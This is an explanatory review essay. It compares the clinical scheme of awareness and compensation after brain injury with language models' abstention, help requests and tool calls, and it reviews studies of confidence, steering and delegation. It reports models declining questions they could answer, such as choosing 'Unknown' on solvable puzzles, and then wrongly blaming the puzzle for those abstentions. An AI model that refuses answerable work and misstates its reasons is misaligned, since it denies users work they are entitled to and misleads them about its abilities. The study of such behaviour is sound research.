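# Do AI systems act in advance on their own limits? Abstention, asking for help and tool choice

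## Awareness and compensation after brain injury, and what would count as the same in AI

Impaired self-awareness is a common result of acquired brain injury, which is brain damage that happens after birth, for instance from a stroke, a blow to the head or a loss of oxygen. People with impaired self-awareness misjudge what they can still do. Some insist that nothing is wrong, while others can list their difficulties in an interview but fail to anticipate them an hour later. Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026), in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, put the share of patients with the impairment at 30 to 50% after a moderate or severe traumatic injury, and cite estimates of 76 to 97% for at least some degree of it in roughly the first year. Therapists care about it because a person who does not expect a difficulty has no reason to prepare for it.

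Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a similar question because they too have tasks they cannot do reliably. When given such a task, a model can decline to answer, ask the user a question, or pass part of the work to another program such as a calculator. The same output could come from recognizing its limits, from a trained habit, or from a line in its instructions. Rehabilitation medicine has had terms for distinguishing such cases since the 1980s.

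### Three types of awareness and four of compensation

The vocabulary comes from *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation* (Crosson, Barco and colleagues, 1989), which divides awareness into three types. *Intellectual awareness* is knowing, as a stored fact, that one has a deficit, as when a patient can say that a brain injury keeps them from walking across the room to the television. *Emergent awareness* is noticing a problem that the deficit causes while it is happening, as when a patient gets stuck while dressing and asks for help with a weak arm. *Anticipatory awareness* is foreseeing, before starting, that the deficit will cause a problem, as when a person with a poor memory writes a grocery list before going to the store. The three examples come from *Interrater Reliability of the Occupational Therapy Anticipatory Awareness Test* (Mahoney, Alvarado and Mendonca,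 2025).

Bandiera, Villalobos and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability*, divide anticipatory awareness into three abilities: expecting that a problem will occur, realising in advance which problem a given deficit will cause, and realising in advance that a given compensation would make the problem less likely. Someone who lacks the third may foresee a problem quite accurately and still do nothing useful about it.

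Crosson and colleagues then sorted compensations, the ways people work around a deficit, by what triggers them. Suppose a man whose memory has been poor since a stroke has eight things to buy.

If a man with a brain injury foresees at home that he will forget half his shopping, and writes a list before he leaves, he is using *anticipatory compensation*, which needs anticipatory awareness. If he sets out without a list, notices in the shop that he is forgetting what he came for, and writes down the items he can still recall, he is using *recognition compensation*, which needs emergent awareness but no foresight. *Informational Practices of Postacute Brain Injury Patients During Personal Recovery* defines the two kinds in the same way, by whether the person anticipates the problem or recognises it. Murphy (2005) explains in *Impaired self-awareness following acquired brain injury* that a patient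 who lacks anticipatory awareness will not start a strategy ahead of a difficult situation, but may start one on noticing that something is going wrong.

He might instead write a list before every shopping trip, even for one pint of milk, because a therapist drilled him in it for weeks. This is *situational compensation*, in which the type of situation triggers the habit. He doesn't have to foresee or notice anything on the day. Intellectual awareness gives him a reason to take up the habit and keep it, and by the scheme's logic the habit requires no more awareness than that.

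In *external compensation*, the prompt comes from someone or something else. His wife hands him the list, or an alarm on his phone reminds him to write one. This requires the least awareness of the four types. Murphy describes external strategies as what remains for people whose memory or reasoning is too badly damaged for them to understand their own deficits. *Adapting Together* (Synovec and Berry, 2017), a guide for clinicians who treat homeless people with brain injuries, notes that a reminder call the day before an appointment can help a patient at any level of awareness, while checking a calendar at a fixed hour each day requires the patient to see the need for it.

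Another shopper would see much the same thing in all four cases, a man reading from a list. To tell the cases apart, you would have to know when he wrote the list, whether he would have written one for the pint of milk, and whether he would have written it without a reminder. It also matters who foresaw the trouble. In the cases of the drilled habit and the list from his wife, the therapist or the wife foresaw it, rather than the man himself.

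### Does one type of awareness require another?

Crosson and colleagues arranged their three types of awareness as a pyramid, with intellectual awareness at the base, emergent awareness above it and anticipatory awareness at the top. Each type requires those below it. There is little evidence for this ordering. By 2005 Murphy could find only one published test of it, by Abreu and colleagues in 2001, and the results did not support a hierarchy. Murphy also doubts that the test measured the right things. It treated patients' predictions before a task as a sign of intellectual awareness, although predicting trouble is close to what anticipatory awareness means.

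A training study that Murphy reports fits the pyramid less well. Sohlberg and colleagues (1998) taught two people with brain injuries compensatory strategies for interrupting less in conversation and shopping for groceries more independently. Their performance improved without any improvement in awareness. A study of two patients cannot establish much about recovery in general, but it does show that successful compensation is not proof of awareness.

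Toglia and Kirk dropped the hierarchy in their 2000 model. They separated stored knowledge about one's own abilities from "on-line" awareness, which arises during a task and covers both assessing the task and catching errors. Each influences the other, but Sigala and colleagues point out that a person can have on-line awareness without intact self-knowledge. On-line awareness also varies with the task, how familiar it is and how tired the person is. In *Revisiting the dynamic comprehensive model of self-awareness*, Toglia and Goverover (2022) reviewed 54 studies that drew on the model and found mixed results on how closely the two are related. One study of traumatic brain injury found no correlation between stored self-knowledge and either emergent or anticipatory awareness. Another found that people with greater self-knowledge also tended to notice more of their errors in laboratory tasks.

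The looser model is the safer starting point for AI. A system may describe its limits correctly but fail to act on them, or act on them without describing them correctly. Prudent behaviour in arithmetic also would not guarantee prudent behaviour on medical questions.

Clinicians are also wary of using interviews to measure awareness. Bivona, Ciurli and colleagues (2020), in *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale*, argue that what patients say about their likely difficulties shows only intellectual awareness, and that assessing anticipatory awareness requires reports of what they do in daily life. Their scale gives a patient 0 for recognising a difficulty spontaneously, 1 for recognising it after a cue from the therapist, and 2 for failing to recognise it even then. At the anticipatory level, it also covers whether the patient can name a strategy, uses it, and applies it in other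 settings. In 25 patients with severe injuries, total scores accounted for 46% of the variation in an experienced neuropsychologist's ratings of anticipatory awareness. A standard interview, and a questionnaire comparing patients' ratings of themselves with their relatives' ratings, added nothing statistically reliable. The 46% figure is rough because it is based on one judge and 25 patients.

The distinction between spontaneous and cued recognition is the more useful part for AI, because asking about a problem can prompt the foresight that the question is meant to detect. In the test that Mahoney and colleagues studied, the therapist asks patients how hard they expect a task such as sorting a week's medication to be, and where they expect to have trouble. A good answer shows that the patient can foresee the problem when asked, but not whether the patient would have thought of it alone.

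### Abstention, help requests and tool calls

Three behaviours of language models might count as compensation. *Abstention* is declining to give an answer or carry out a task. A *help request* is a question to a person, or a handover to another agent, made to complete a task. A *tool call* is text in a certain form that causes the surrounding software to run an outside program, such as a search engine or calculator, and return the result to the model. That software, together with its instructions and tool descriptions, is the *scaffold* or *harness*.

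An AI system can lack either an ability or something the task requires. A *capability limit* is something the system cannot do reliably, such as multiplying two twelve-digit numbers without a calculator. A *task gap* is information or a prerequisite missing from the task. For example, if a user writes "book me a table for Friday" without naming a city, even the most capable assistant would have to ask which one. Only a capability limit resembles a deficit after brain injury.

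All four clinical triggers have a plausible counterpart in the multiplication example. The model may call the calculator because something in its internal state, as it reads the two numbers, indicates that it would get the product wrong. It may start multiplying unaided, get two different answers, and then call the calculator. It may call the calculator for every multiplication, even 3 × 4, because training rewarded that. Or the harness may contain the sentence "use the calculator for all arithmetic". All four lead to the same tool call on the twelve-digit numbers, so counting sensible tool calls cannot show which trigger was responsible.

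### When a system should answer, abstain or use a tool

A simple scoring rule shows what a system ought to do if it did know its chances. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and abstaining scores 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is greater than zero, and so better than abstaining, exactly when

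*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

The right-hand side is the *threshold*, the confidence below which the system should abstain. With no penalty for errors, the threshold is 0 and the system should always guess. It rises to 0.75 when *c* = 3 and to 0.9 when *c* = 9.

Now suppose a model's decision uses a 0.8 chance of being right on a certain kind of question, when the true chance is 0.6. With *c* = 3, the model answers because 0.8 is above 0.75. If its estimate were right, it would gain an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points per question. Its actual average is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. The model follows the rule correctly, but because its estimate is too high, it loses an average of 60 points over a hundred such questions, whereas abstaining on all of them would leave it at zero.

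Overconfidence of this size changes the decision only when the penalty *c* is between 1.5 and 4. At the true success rate of 0.6, answering is the better choice only if *c* is below 1.5, but at the believed rate of 0.8 it would be the better choice up to *c* = 4. Outside that range, the overconfident model acts the same as a well-informed one, so an experiment with a single penalty could miss the overconfidence.

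A tool adds a third option. Let *q* be the probability of being right after using the tool, and *k* the cost of using it, in the same points. Calling the tool beats answering unaided when

*p* < *q* − *k*/(1 + *c*),

and it beats abstaining when *q* > (*c* + *k*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 3, a tool that brings success to 0.9 and costs 0.2 points is worth calling whenever *p* is below 0.85, and it earns 0.4 points on average. The overconfident model, at 0.8, calls it and comes to no harm. If the cost rises to 0.5 the cut-off falls to 0.775. The tool would still earn 0.1 points, but the model now prefers to answer alone, expects 0.2, and loses 0.6.

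The same rule applies to asking for help, where *q* is the chance of success after the person replies and *k* is the value of that person's time. In both cases *q* depends on the task. A calculator doesn't help with a question about a poem, so a system must estimate how much the remedy would help as well as its own weakness. This corresponds to the third ability in Bandiera and colleagues' definition.

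### Measuring confidence

The rule needs a value for *p*, which could come from a model's internal confidence or its stated confidence. *Internal confidence* is information inside the model, or in its output probabilities, that tracks how likely its answer is to be right. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. It might give "Canberra" 0.92 and "Sydney" 0.05 when asked for the capital of Australia, but spread the probability thinly over thirty different years when asked when an obscure village was founded. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes, in words or numbers, about how likely its answer is to be right. The model could write "I am 95% sure" after both questions, because that statement is further output and doesn't have to match the probabilities behind the answer.

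Either kind of confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted and actual success rates. Of a hundred answers given with a confidence of 0.8, about eighty should be right. *Discrimination* is how well the predictions separate successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6.

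A model can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If it is right 60% of the time and reports 0.6 confidence on every question, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, and no confidence threshold can help it choose which questions to decline. If it reports 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.95 whenever it is wrong, its AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.75 lets every error through. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would stop every error without rejecting any correct answers.

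Two techniques examine a model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes between input and output. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from these activations. For example, they might give a model a thousand trivia questions, record the activations at the end of each question, before any answer appears, and note which questions the model then gets right. They train the probe on eight hundred of these questions and test it on the other two hundred. If it predicts success well, the activations contained information about the outcome before the model answered, but the probe cannot show that the model uses this information.

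Researchers can address that point with *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations and seeing how its behaviour changes. The direction might be the average activation on questions the model gets right minus the average on those it gets wrong. If adding it makes the model abstain less on hard questions, and adding a random direction of the same size does not, then whatever the direction encodes probably affects the decision to abstain. The random direction is needed as a control because a large enough change in almost any direction can disrupt a network.

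### Four tests

The clinical distinctions and the scoring rule together suggest four questions to ask about any abstention, help request or tool call. These questions are one reading of the analogy, not an established standard in either field. They concern only function, so a system could do well on all four without having any experience of its limits.

*Does the decision come before the attempt?* This question separates a shopping list written at home from one written in the aisle. Many language models write out long working before a final answer. If a model declines only after two pages of failed algebra, it is responding to a problem that has already occurred, which is the counterpart of recognition compensation. Evidence of foresight has to come from a decision made at the outset or from measurements taken before any working. Even then, the network may have computed a candidate answer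 internally before its first word, so "before the attempt" can only mean before the visible attempt.

One test is whether the decision follows the system's own success rate rather than general difficulty. A model that declines questions that look hard to anybody may be responding to their appearance, as the man with the drilled habit responds to going shopping. Comparing two models on the same questions can help. If one is strong in chemistry and weak in history, and the other is the reverse, each should decline more often in its weak subject. If both decline the same questions, general difficulty is the more likely explanation.

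*Does internal confidence cause the decision?* A model's confidence can correlate with its decision without causing it. An unfamiliar name in a question might lower the model's confidence and separately trigger a stock refusal learned in training. Likewise, the man with the stroke could know that his memory is poor but carry a list only because his wife put it in his pocket. Probes and correlations cannot rule this out, but an intervention such as steering can if it changes confidence and little else.

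*Does the decision change with the stakes?* This test comes from the scoring rule, because Crosson's definitions of the three types of awareness don't mention stakes. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises from one third of a point to three points, the chance of being right above which the model should answer rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The model should then switch from answering to declining a question it has a 0.6 chance of getting right. It should still answer a question at 0.9 and still decline one at 0.1. A rise in abstention alone is weak evidence, because an announced penalty is an external cue, and a model that has learned to become cautious when warned would decline more questions at every level, including 0.9.

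## The view that models monitor their own confidence and act on it

One view is that language models have something that works like the shopper's foresight. On this view, a model estimates how likely it is to be right and abstains if the estimate falls below a threshold. Training and instructions can raise or lower the threshold, but the estimate comes from the model's own processing of the question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) make a detailed experimental case for this view in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

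They separate two stages. In the first, the model arrives at a confidence *C*. In the second, it compares *C* with a threshold *T*, and its probability of abstaining is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*T* − *C*)/*τ*)).

When *C* equals *T*, the model abstains half the time. *τ* sets how gradual the switch is. With a threshold of 77% and a *τ* of 20 points, a model that is 97% confident abstains 27% of the time, and one that is 57% confident abstains 73% of the time. As *τ* approaches zero, the formula becomes the strict cut-off of the scoring rule. If the view is right, an experimenter should be able to change how often a model abstains by altering its confidence or moving its threshold.

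### Opt-out experiments with animals

The AI tests follow a design from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence in words. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, describes an experiment that Foote and Crystal ran on rats in 2007. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long by pressing one of two levers. On most trials the rat could decline the test before the levers appeared, and on the rest it had to take it. A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining earned three. The rats declined more often when the noise was close to the border between short and long. On those hard noises, they were also more accurate when they had chosen the test than when they had no choice. This second result is stronger evidence that the rats were monitoring their confidence, because a rat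 that only avoided noises of middling length would be no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced tests of the same length. Hampton had found both results in memory tests on monkeys in 2001.

Researchers took this as evidence of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, lists similar findings in dolphins, rhesus monkeys and honeybees. But Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008), in *The comparative study of metacognition*, used formal models to show that rewarding an animal for declining leaves room for a simpler explanation. In the model that Crystal describes, the pull to decline is the same for every noise, while the pulls to answer "short" and "long" vary with the noise and are both weak near the border. The simulated animal makes whichever response has the strongest pull. It therefore declines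 the hard noises and does better on the tests it chooses to take, although it has no estimate of its own chances. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, likewise argue that animals in these experiments are estimating risks in the world and need not represent their own uncertainty.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes. One reason is that monkeys still choose sensibly when they must accept or decline a test before seeing the possible answers, so declining does not compete with choosing an answer.

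The competition explanation extends easily to a language model choosing among four answers and a fifth option to decline. If the option to decline has a fixed strength, the model chooses it whenever all four answers are weaker. Functionally, low confidence would still be causing the abstention. But this mechanism works only when the answers and the option to decline compete at the same moment, so it would not let a model judge at the start of a long task whether it is going to fail.

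### GPT-4o with and without a way to decline

Kumaran and colleagues first measured confidence when abstaining was impossible. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and gave each four possible answers. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose one by replying with a single number, and it answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

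The model's confidence was the probability it gave to the number it chose, after a correction called temperature scaling. This divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which the researchers pick using a separate set of questions so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, which turns a raw probability of 97%, with 1% on each of the other options, into about 50%. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out, this rescaling changes nothing inside the model, so good calibration afterwards is not evidence of self-knowledge. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, is more informative. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 alongside the calibration, but only 0.75 for the 1,000 test questions in their supplement.

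In the second phase, they asked the same questions but added a fifth option, not answering. They warned the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%.

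GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it declined in the second. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues compared the effect of confidence with the effects of question difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and a numerical summary of the question's wording and topic. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. They estimated the threshold at which GPT-4o abstains half the time to be about 77% confidence.

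Confidence predicts GPT-4o's decisions less closely than these comparisons suggest. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model of the decisions that uses confidence alone scores 0.106, and adding all the other predictors raises this only to 0.139, so most of the variation in what GPT-4o declined remains unexplained. The 77% also depends on the analysis. The supplement's coefficients for confidence alone put the halfway point at 2.746/4.871, or 56%, and it is 77% only when the other predictors are included at their average values. The 77% is better read as a summary of behaviour than as a quantity stored in the network.

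The controls for a question's appearance are incomplete too. Kumaran and colleagues used the summary of wording and topic to detect decisions based only on appearance, but the ten components they kept account for only 23% of the variation in the full summary.

### How good were GPT-4o's choices?

The first phase makes it possible to estimate how GPT-4o would have done on the questions it declined. It got 637 of the 1,000 questions right when it had to answer. In the second phase it answered 434 and got 300 of them right. If it had also got 300 of those 434 right in the first phase, the remaining 337 right answers must have been on the 566 questions it later declined:

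(637 − 300) / 566 ≈ 0.60.

GPT-4o would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, compared with 69% of those it answered. The 60% is an estimate, because adding the option to decline changed some of its answers. On 82% of questions, its top choice among the four real answers was the same as in the first phase. If it had 270 correct first-phase answers on the questions it later answered, rather than the assumed 300, the estimate rises to 65%. If it had 330, the estimate falls to 54%.

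Whether it was wise to decline those questions depends on the penalty for errors, which the instructions left unstated. The scoring rule from the previous section gives these totals over 1,000 questions:

| Points lost per wrong answer | Answering everything | GPT-4o's actual choices | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 274 | 166 | 0 |
| 2 | −89 | 32 | 0 |
| 3 | −452 | −102 | 0 |

GPT-4o's choices about when to answer score higher than both always answering and always abstaining only when the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 1.5 and 2.2 points. Selecting questions by the model's measured confidence, which has an AUROC of 0.75, would have worked better. If the confidences of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would give an accuracy of roughly 80%.

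Another result also supports the claim that GPT-4o's decisions about whether to abstain depend on its internal state at the time. Kumaran and colleagues measured how hard each question was by running GPT-4o on it twenty times with the answers in different orders and recording how often it was right. They treat this score as a property of the question, but it is also GPT-4o's own success rate, which a well-informed decision to abstain should follow. Taken alone, the score predicted abstention much less well than confidence did, with a fit of 0.019 against 0.106. This also means that GPT-4o's internal state is a poor guide to whether it can answer the question.

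Kumaran and colleagues found the same link between confidence and abstention in three other models, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, which abstained on 27% to 82% of the questions. They left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4%. Llama could have a very low confidence threshold for abstaining, or its decisions could be unrelated to its confidence, and forty declined questions are too few to tell which. The evidence therefore covers only models that readily abstain when given the option.

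### Steering Gemma

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues used steering to test whether confidence causes abstention. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They selected two groups of 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the abstain option present. The margin between Gemma's confidence in the best answer and its confidence in abstaining was large in the first group and small in the second. They subtracted the average activations on the second group from those on the first to get a "high-confidence" direction.

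They added this direction, or its reverse, while Gemma read 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering the other way lowered it to 7.0%. Because the two directions had opposite effects, steering probably did not merely disrupt the network. Accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as Gemma went from answering a third of the questions to nearly all. By the same kind of calculation as before, Gemma got about half of the additional questions right, twice the 25% expected from guessing.

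This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, so a direction built from it will reflect any general tendency to pick the fifth option, whatever its cause. A direction representing general caution could have had the same effect. A cleaner test would be to build the direction from first-phase answers, when there was no fifth option, and check whether it changes abstention in the second phase.

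Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining towards the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule linking confidence to abstention. Controlling for question difficulty made little difference. But Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than each of the other four. The "shift of confidence" is a change in the gap between the fifth option and the other four, so it would account for much of the effect even if the direction had nothing to do with Gemma's chance of being right.

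Probes trained on Gemma's activations in the first phase, at the last position before the answer, could partly predict both its internal and its stated confidence. They also predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for both kinds of confidence. Difficulty, topic and the availability of relevant text did not account for this either. So Gemma's activations contain some other information about which questions it will decline, before it has the option to decline them, and nobody has identified what that information is. It doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of the right answer, since a probe for correctness added nothing to the prediction.

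### Telling a model where its threshold is

In the fourth phase, the researchers tried to change the threshold. They told each model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, to answer if that probability was above a stated percentage, and otherwise to reply "5", which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. This report counts that reply as a help request, although the models never received any help. The researchers repeated all the questions with thresholds from 0 to 100% in steps of ten.

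GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and at any given threshold it abstained more on questions where its first-phase confidence was low. Both effects were about equally strong. The two-stage view predicts this pattern, whereas a warning alone might make the model more cautious on all questions, regardless of its confidence.

However, GPT-4o did not follow the instruction exactly. According to the fitted equation, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was 1.80 times its confidence minus 97.6. At 80% confidence, that threshold was about 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would keep answering until the threshold reached 80%. Below about 54% confidence, GPT-4o would abstain more often than not even with a threshold of zero. DeepSeek followed the instruction most closely, switching to abstention at a threshold of about 76% when its confidence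 was 80%.

With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of these made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time, and the researchers used the one that made it abstain every time. Choosing the prompt this way inflates the apparent effect of the threshold on Gemma, but not obviously the effect of confidence, which played no part in the choice. The results also show that whether Gemma acts on a threshold at all can depend on phrasing, even when the meaning is unchanged.

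### Stated confidence as a second influence

After the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own answers and asked it to rate its confidence in them on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for internal confidence. Yet in all four models it helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for internal confidence. For GPT-4o in the second phase, with the other predictors included, the fit was 0.153 using internal confidence, 0.148 using stated confidence and 0.215 using both. For Gemma, stated confidence was a better predictor than internal confidence.

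Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models evaluate their answers using more than the probabilities used to choose them, and that this evaluation affects whether they abstain. The result counts against the simplest competition model, in which only the strength of the four answers matters. But a general tendency to be cautious about certain questions would also lower the rating and raise the abstention rate. Gemma's ratings were barely better than chance at identifying its errors, so whatever they share with its decisions has little to do with whether its answers are correct.

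### Delegating to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested more models and controlled more directly for how hard a question looks. In the Delegate Game, a model must either answer each question or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. The model first sees 50 earlier questions with feedback on the teammate's answers, so it can estimate how good the teammate is. There is no penalty for errors or for delegating, so the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is lower than the teammate's.

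Ackerman had already given each model the same questions without a teammate to see which it could answer. They were factual and scientific questions, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. The analysis controlled for each question's topic, type of answer, length and proportion of non-alphabetic characters. For the science questions, it also controlled for difficulty as rated by people. Where token probabilities were available, it controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The correlation that remains after these controls is called a partial correlation. It will be positive if a model answers more of the questions it can get right, and not just because they look easy.

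Many models showed a reliable but small effect. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation between being right in the earlier test and choosing to answer was 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the remaining variation. The effect was small partly because the models' internal confidence was a weak guide to correctness. Ackerman therefore also used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With this measure, the best model's partial correlation was close to 0.5, or about a quarter of the remaining variation. Newer models generally did better.

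Surface features often predicted delegation at least as well as internal confidence did. Nearly 30% of the features that reliably affected delegation changed it in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more on factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those questions.

Some models hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate that had got every earlier question right, when the best policy was to delegate everything. OpenAI's models leaned towards answering in all but one of Ackerman's comparisons, and GPT-5 did so most strongly. Ackerman suspects this habit comes from training. A strong leaning can hide good judgement or make it useless. Watson separates bias from judgement in a simulation of evolving animals. Each animal had a fixed bias for or against attempting a task, and an ability to judge its own chances that carried a penalty.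 When the chance of success hardly varied, the animals evolved the bias but not the ability.

The practical benefit was small. A team that divides questions well should do better than either member alone, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, achieved this, gaining 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

Ackerman also addressed the competition explanation. In one version of the game, a model could at first reply only "answer" or "delegate", and saw the question again if it chose to answer, so no answer could compete with the option to delegate. In the models Ackerman retested, delegation still generally followed entropy, though less closely. This is probably the best evidence in either study that some models can use a sense of their own confidence before giving an answer. The evidence is correlational because Ackerman did not alter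 the models' activations.

The form of the choice also affected the models' decisions. In a simpler game, models gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and scored zero if they passed. Their decisions were more closely tied to their guesses about what educated people would know than they were in the Delegate Game. A benchmark that lets models pass may therefore measure how hard they think a question is for people, and reveal less about their own confidence than a game with a teammate would.

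### Anticipating one's own answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer, right or wrong. The model sees a question from the earlier test with its original answer hidden, is told that the answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. To succeed, it must work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told only that its earlier response had been "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers in that version and 60% after being told it was wrong, the rate has risen by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.5.

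The best models scored at about that level. Some could have done so without anticipating anything, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making their answers more erratic. Ackerman looked for signs of each strategy in the models' accuracy, their entropy and how often they moved to their original second choice. On both multiple-choice sets, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that none of these strategies could explain.

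These were not the models that did best at delegating, so predicting one's answer and judging one's chances appear to be separate abilities. A model may also fail to use the information it has about its own answers. When Grok 3, a model from xAI, passed a short-answer question to its teammate, it sometimes added what it would have said, and on factual questions this often matched its answer in the earlier test. Yet when it had to avoid its earlier answers in the Second Chance Game, on the same sets of questions, it changed them no more often than it would have anyway.

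## The view that models follow trained or prompted cues

A rival view holds that a model learns during training which kinds of response go with which kinds of prompt, and acts on those cues without estimating its own chances of success. On this view, it declines a question that resembles those that trainers rewarded it for declining, and it calls a tool when the prompt describes one that seems to fit the request. This corresponds to situational compensation, like the shopping list that a therapist drilled the man with the stroke to write. When the cue is an instruction in the prompt, the behavior is closer to external compensation.

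A model that follows trained or prompted cues would often behave sensibly. Its developers might collect questions that models tend to get wrong, such as questions about next year's election or people who do not exist, and train the model to decline them. Even if the model learned only what those questions look like, it would still decline many questions it cannot answer, so its abstentions would correlate with its errors. The developers would have foreseen the trouble, as the therapist did. This view also assumes little, because language models already recognise types of text and continue them suitably.

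If this view is right, changing the cue but not the model's ability to do the task should change its behaviour, and changing the ability but not the cue should leave it unchanged. Most experiments test the first prediction, which is easier to check. Confirming it does not establish the view, because in Kumaran and colleagues' two-stage model a cue can move the threshold while confidence still determines which questions fall below it.

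### Adding "Unknown" to the answers

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models 1,000 logic puzzles from two collections, FLD and FOLIO. Each puzzle lists some facts and a conclusion, which the model must judge true or false. Every puzzle had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, three commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%.

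Ling and colleagues make four claims about this effect, which they test in ten experimental settings.

| Claim | Settings | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| An extra option can trigger abstention without genuine uncertainty | 1: offer only True and False. 2: add "Unknown". 3: letter the options A to C. 4: replace "Unknown" with a synonym or a random word | Lettering the options changed abstention by at most 6.3 points, and random words such as "Cerulean" by at most 6.2 |
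| Models deny that they can answer, even when they can | 5: remove the option and ask again. 6: ask models why they abstained | Models got 66% right when they had to choose, but blamed the puzzle for at least 94.6% of their abstentions |
| Later layers override a correct answer | 7: have a classifier read the conclusion from the written reasoning. 8: follow the probability of "Unknown" through the layers | The classifier's failures to find the right answer rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%. "Unknown" gained probability mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers |
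| The effect is not random noise | 9: repeat the test three times, and add puzzles whose right answer is "Unknown". 10: vary difficulty, sampling randomness, tuning, model size and option order | Models abstained again all three times on 66.1% of the puzzles they had declined. Harder puzzles and instruction tuning raised abstention |

The best evidence for the cue view comes from a comparison with ordinary multiple-choice questions. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four sets of these questions, the models chose it on at most 7.4% of the questions in any set. GPT-5.4-nano chose it on 5.6% of the questions in one set, LogiQA, although it had answered only 50.6% correctly before the option was added. On the FOLIO puzzles, it had answered 84.2% correctly, but it chose "Unknown" on 22.2%. The type of question evidently mattered more than the chance of error, since a model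 that applied a single confidence threshold to both sets should have abstained more on LogiQA.

The random-word result is less striking given the wording of the prompt with the third option, which asked whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined. The researchers kept that wording when they replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean", so the natural reading is that "Cerulean" stands for "undetermined". One model wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

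"Unknown" is also a valid answer in these puzzles, meaning that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof may wrongly conclude that none exists, which is an error about the puzzle rather than a judgement about its own ability. This would explain why the models nearly always gave the puzzle as the reason when asked why they had abstained.

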